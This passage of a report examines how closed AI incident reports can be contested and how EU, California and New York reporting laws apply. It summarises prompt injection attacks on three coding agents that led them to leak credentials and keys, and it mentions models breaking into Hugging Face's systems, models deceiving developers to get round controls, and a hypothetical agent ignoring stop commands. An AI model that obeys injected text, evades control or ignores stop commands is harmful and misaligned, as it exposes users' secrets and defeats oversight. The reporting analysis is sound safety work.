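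The best protection is to let an alert trigger only an investigation. If a test with fictional handovers finds no fault, the attacker has wasted about an hour of one person's time. An alert that automatically triggered a return to an older model would give the attacker much more power. The investigator should still record what the test covered, because genuine reports may be mixed with the false ones.

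## Who outside the intake desk can overturn a closure?

A company can re-read its closed reports or search them for patterns, but only if it wants to. A reporter who thinks a closure was wrong can appeal, or take the report to somebody else:

| Route | Who decides | Power over the company | Time | Reporter's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The company, sometimes prompted by its platform | Can reopen the report | Five days for the Claude ticket | Delay |
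| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | The coordinator's staff | Can publish but not order a repair | About 45 days to publication | The coordinator may decline the case |
| Incident database | Volunteer or non-profit editors | Publicity only | No deadline | Exposure of private details |
| Regulator | Officials | Depends on the law, and may include fines | Often no deadline for answering the public | Retaliation, for employees |
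| Publication | The reporter | Public pressure | Immediate | Losing a bounty or legal protection |

### Appeals, coordinators and publicity

An appeal usually goes back to the organisation that closed the report. A platform can ask its client to reconsider, but the client decides what to repair. Anthropic reversed its decision on the Claude ticket, whose reporter had a public audience. Allan Brooks asked OpenAI's support desk to escalate his case and got a stock message about hallucinations.

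The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) offers a second review by people who don't work for the company. Of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Anthropic's combine anonymous reporting, coordination with other organisations and a route to public disclosure. Once CERT/CC takes a case, the company can't end it by closing a ticket. CERT/CC's long-standing default is to publish 45 days after it first receives a report, whether or not the company has a fix.

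Some people who need this route can't use it. CERT/CC accepts only vulnerabilities, so it would probably have turned Brooks away. Its form has 13 required fields, compared with five on Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues also found that few AI researchers knew about such coordinators.

An incident database would be more likely to accept Brooks's report, but its editors can't make OpenAI answer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that these databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure, partly because industry and government have little involvement in them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

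Someone whose report is closed can publish it without anyone's permission. Anthropic's reversal and Apple's review of Bynario's findings both came after publicity. But attackers can also read what is published. A researcher who breaks a bounty programme's disclosure rules may lose the payment and the company's promise not to sue. A user may have to expose private conversations, and a parent with one screenshot of a pharmacy chatbot has no audience.

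### Three paid reports and no public advisory

Even when a reporter persuades the company, other people may not be warned. Aonan Guan, the researcher whose Claude Code report Anthropic marked as a duplicate, also found flaws in three AI coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. All three worked inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on software projects, and read text that strangers could write.

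The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes the attacks. Guan put instructions for Anthropic's agent in the title of a proposed code change, and the agent posted stolen credentials in a comment. Google's agent published its own access key after Guan added a fake "trusted content section" to a discussion. He targeted GitHub's Copilot with a comment that the agent could read but people could not see on the page.

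Anthropic received its report in October 2025, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

Anthropic also added to the security notes in its documentation, but none of the companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security scanners use these entries to warn people about outdated software, so someone still running an old version of one of the agents might never learn about the flaw.

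The Next Web explains that companies have no established procedure for disclosing prompt injection flaws, which they can often fix only in part. A public warning about a partly fixed flaw can help attackers, but users need the warning most when the fix is incomplete, because they may have to restrict what the agent can access.

The lack of public advisories also affected other developers. Similar attacks worked on all three products, so an advisory about one might have led the other companies to check theirs. CERT/CC could have contacted all three companies at once and issued a CVE itself. Each report would still count as a success in most triage statistics, because the company accepted it and paid.

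### What gives an outside body an independent view

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They ask whether each system is meant for learning or for holding someone accountable, who reports to whom, and whether it covers safety, security or rights. They also ask how close to harm an event must have come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens after a report arrives.

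For someone contesting a closure, who reports matters most. A body that hears only from companies will mostly hear about the failures that companies have recognised. In aviation, one study estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported.

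In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, only 10% of consumers with a product problem had told a government agency, while 81% had told the retailer or service provider and 26% the manufacturer. An AI regulator that relies on the public to find its form will miss many failures that company support staff already know about. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center makes reporting easier by taking many kinds of report at one contact point and forwarding each to the right agency.

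The recipient's own interests also affect what gets reported and collected. Companies may tell regulators less because regulators can punish them, and a regulator may avoid collecting reports that would make it look bad. Agencies without regulatory power tend to earn more trust, which is why NASA runs the US aviation reporting system. The aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish the people who sent them.

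That arrangement is hard to copy. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions, and they compete fiercely. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI.

They also find that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages candid reports. But overturning a closure requires some of both. NASA's analysts may hear about a hazard early but can't order a repair. A regulator that can fine a company can't question a closure it hasn't heard about. Two linked bodies could serve both purposes, as long as the one receiving reports can pass on a warning without exposing the reporter.

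Wei and Heim drew these lessons from case studies and did not measure how often an outside body gets a company to change its decision. They also left out security incidents such as the attack on Claude, which may need different procedures.

### The reporting laws in December 2026

Three laws would bring governments into this process, but their dates and thresholds leave out most of the failures discussed so far:

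| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | No. High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No. Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Can the public use the same route? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What starts the clock | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
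| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. According to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, incident reporting now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists the old start date of 2 August 2026.

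Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The AI Office will also receive Article 73 reports from providers under its exclusive supervision, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

When Article 73 applies, companies will have ten days to report a death and two days to report a widespread breach of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must then act within seven days. A company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the investigation. Article 73 gives reporters outside the company no role, although Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act.

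California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

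Both states set the bar for a critical safety incident very high. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which closely follows California's, covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
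- developers lose control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A pharmacy chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to one child would probably not qualify, and neither would Brooks's conversations or Rehberger's flaw.

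After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned about the intrusion because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

A threshold based on serious harm keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes most of the warnings that come before a disaster. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. On 18 November, California's government proposed expanding incident reporting, along with state safety standards and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not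 yet law.

### Does a company's own label decide whether it must report?

Suppose a hospital tells a developer on 1 March 2027 that an AI agent ignored repeated commands to stop and injured a patient. A triager closes the report as "informative" the same day. On 1 June, an engineer re-reads it and confirms that the developer had lost control of the model.

In California, the reporting section doesn't settle when the company discovered the incident. The company could argue that it did so on 1 June and has until 16 June to report it. The state could reply that the company discovered it on receiving the hospital's message, which would make the deadline 16 March.

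New York's wording gives the company less discretion. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours also start when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the hospital's report contained those facts, the deadline passed on 4 March, whatever closing code the triager chose. Courts have not yet decided whether a developer "learns" the facts in a report when its own triager reads them, or when a bounty platform's triager does.

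European companies will have two chances to decide that the duty to report incidents doesn't apply to them. A provider first assesses whether its system is high-risk, and may rely on an exception for systems that pose no significant risk. After an incident, the provider also makes the first judgment about whether the system caused it. The link only has to be reasonably likely, not proven, but someone at the company still has to make that judgment.

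### Could mandatory reporting make staff look away?

If a legal reporting deadline starts when a company recognises an incident, the company has a reason not to recognise it. Its lawyers might discourage staff from investigating a report that looks serious. The reporting duty would then make wrong closures more common.

Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies exploit such openings. Some US states exempted stolen data from breach notification if it was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. During investigations by the US car-safety regulator, manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving auditors less to re-read.

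Fines deter a company from staying silent about an incident only if it expects to be caught. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But with a 5% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $50,000, which could easily be less than the cost of investigating the incident and explaining it to the state.

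Even if discovery were certain, a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, because New York fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company would probably worry more about lawsuits and lost customers.

Outside reporters strengthen the reply because they make discovery more likely. If the hospital also told the state and this raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 60%, the expected fine would rise from $50,000 to $600,000. The company also could no longer assume that closing the ticket had kept the event private.

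Employees could do the same, but they take a greater personal risk. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The only person to have read a closed report may be an analyst at a bounty platform, who doesn't work for the developer.

Confidentiality can also make reporting less risky for companies. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. But other developers and the original reporter may learn nothing from a confidential report, as happened with Guan's findings.

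Evidence from data-breach laws suggests that compulsory reporting can work despite evasion. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim summarise, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. States that closed the encryption loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. But stolen data is much easier to define than a new kind of AI failure, so these results are better evidence of the value of closing loopholes than of the likely effect of the AI laws.

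Staff may therefore look away, but the risk depends heavily on how the duty is worded. If the deadline starts running when the company applies a label, staff have an incentive to avoid applying it. New York's reasonable-belief test removes much of that incentive, because an unread or badly read report can still count against the company.

### The state's own intake desk

If a reporter turns to the state, another triager screens the report. California's portal is open to the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the law requires the form to include questions about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A care home manager would need legal help to answer the first question and could not answer the second.

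In both states, the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. Officials could therefore leave every public report unread without breaking the law, and neither law sets a deadline for replying to the people who sent them. New York also rules out private lawsuits under the Act, so someone whose report is ignored can't use it to sue the company.

Public offices face the same shortage of time and fear of false alarms as company desks, and the closures at NHTSA and the FBI show how serious the consequences can be. New York's office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It can charge large developers for its running costs, which should make hiring easier. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November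 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), but that unit can act on a missed incident only if somebody notices it.

California can still choose how its Office of Emergency Services triages incident information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The annual summary that the office must produce from January 2027 only has to cover incidents it has reviewed, so a warning from the public that nobody read would not appear. The office could choose to add a count of unread public reports, which would at least show legislators how many there are.
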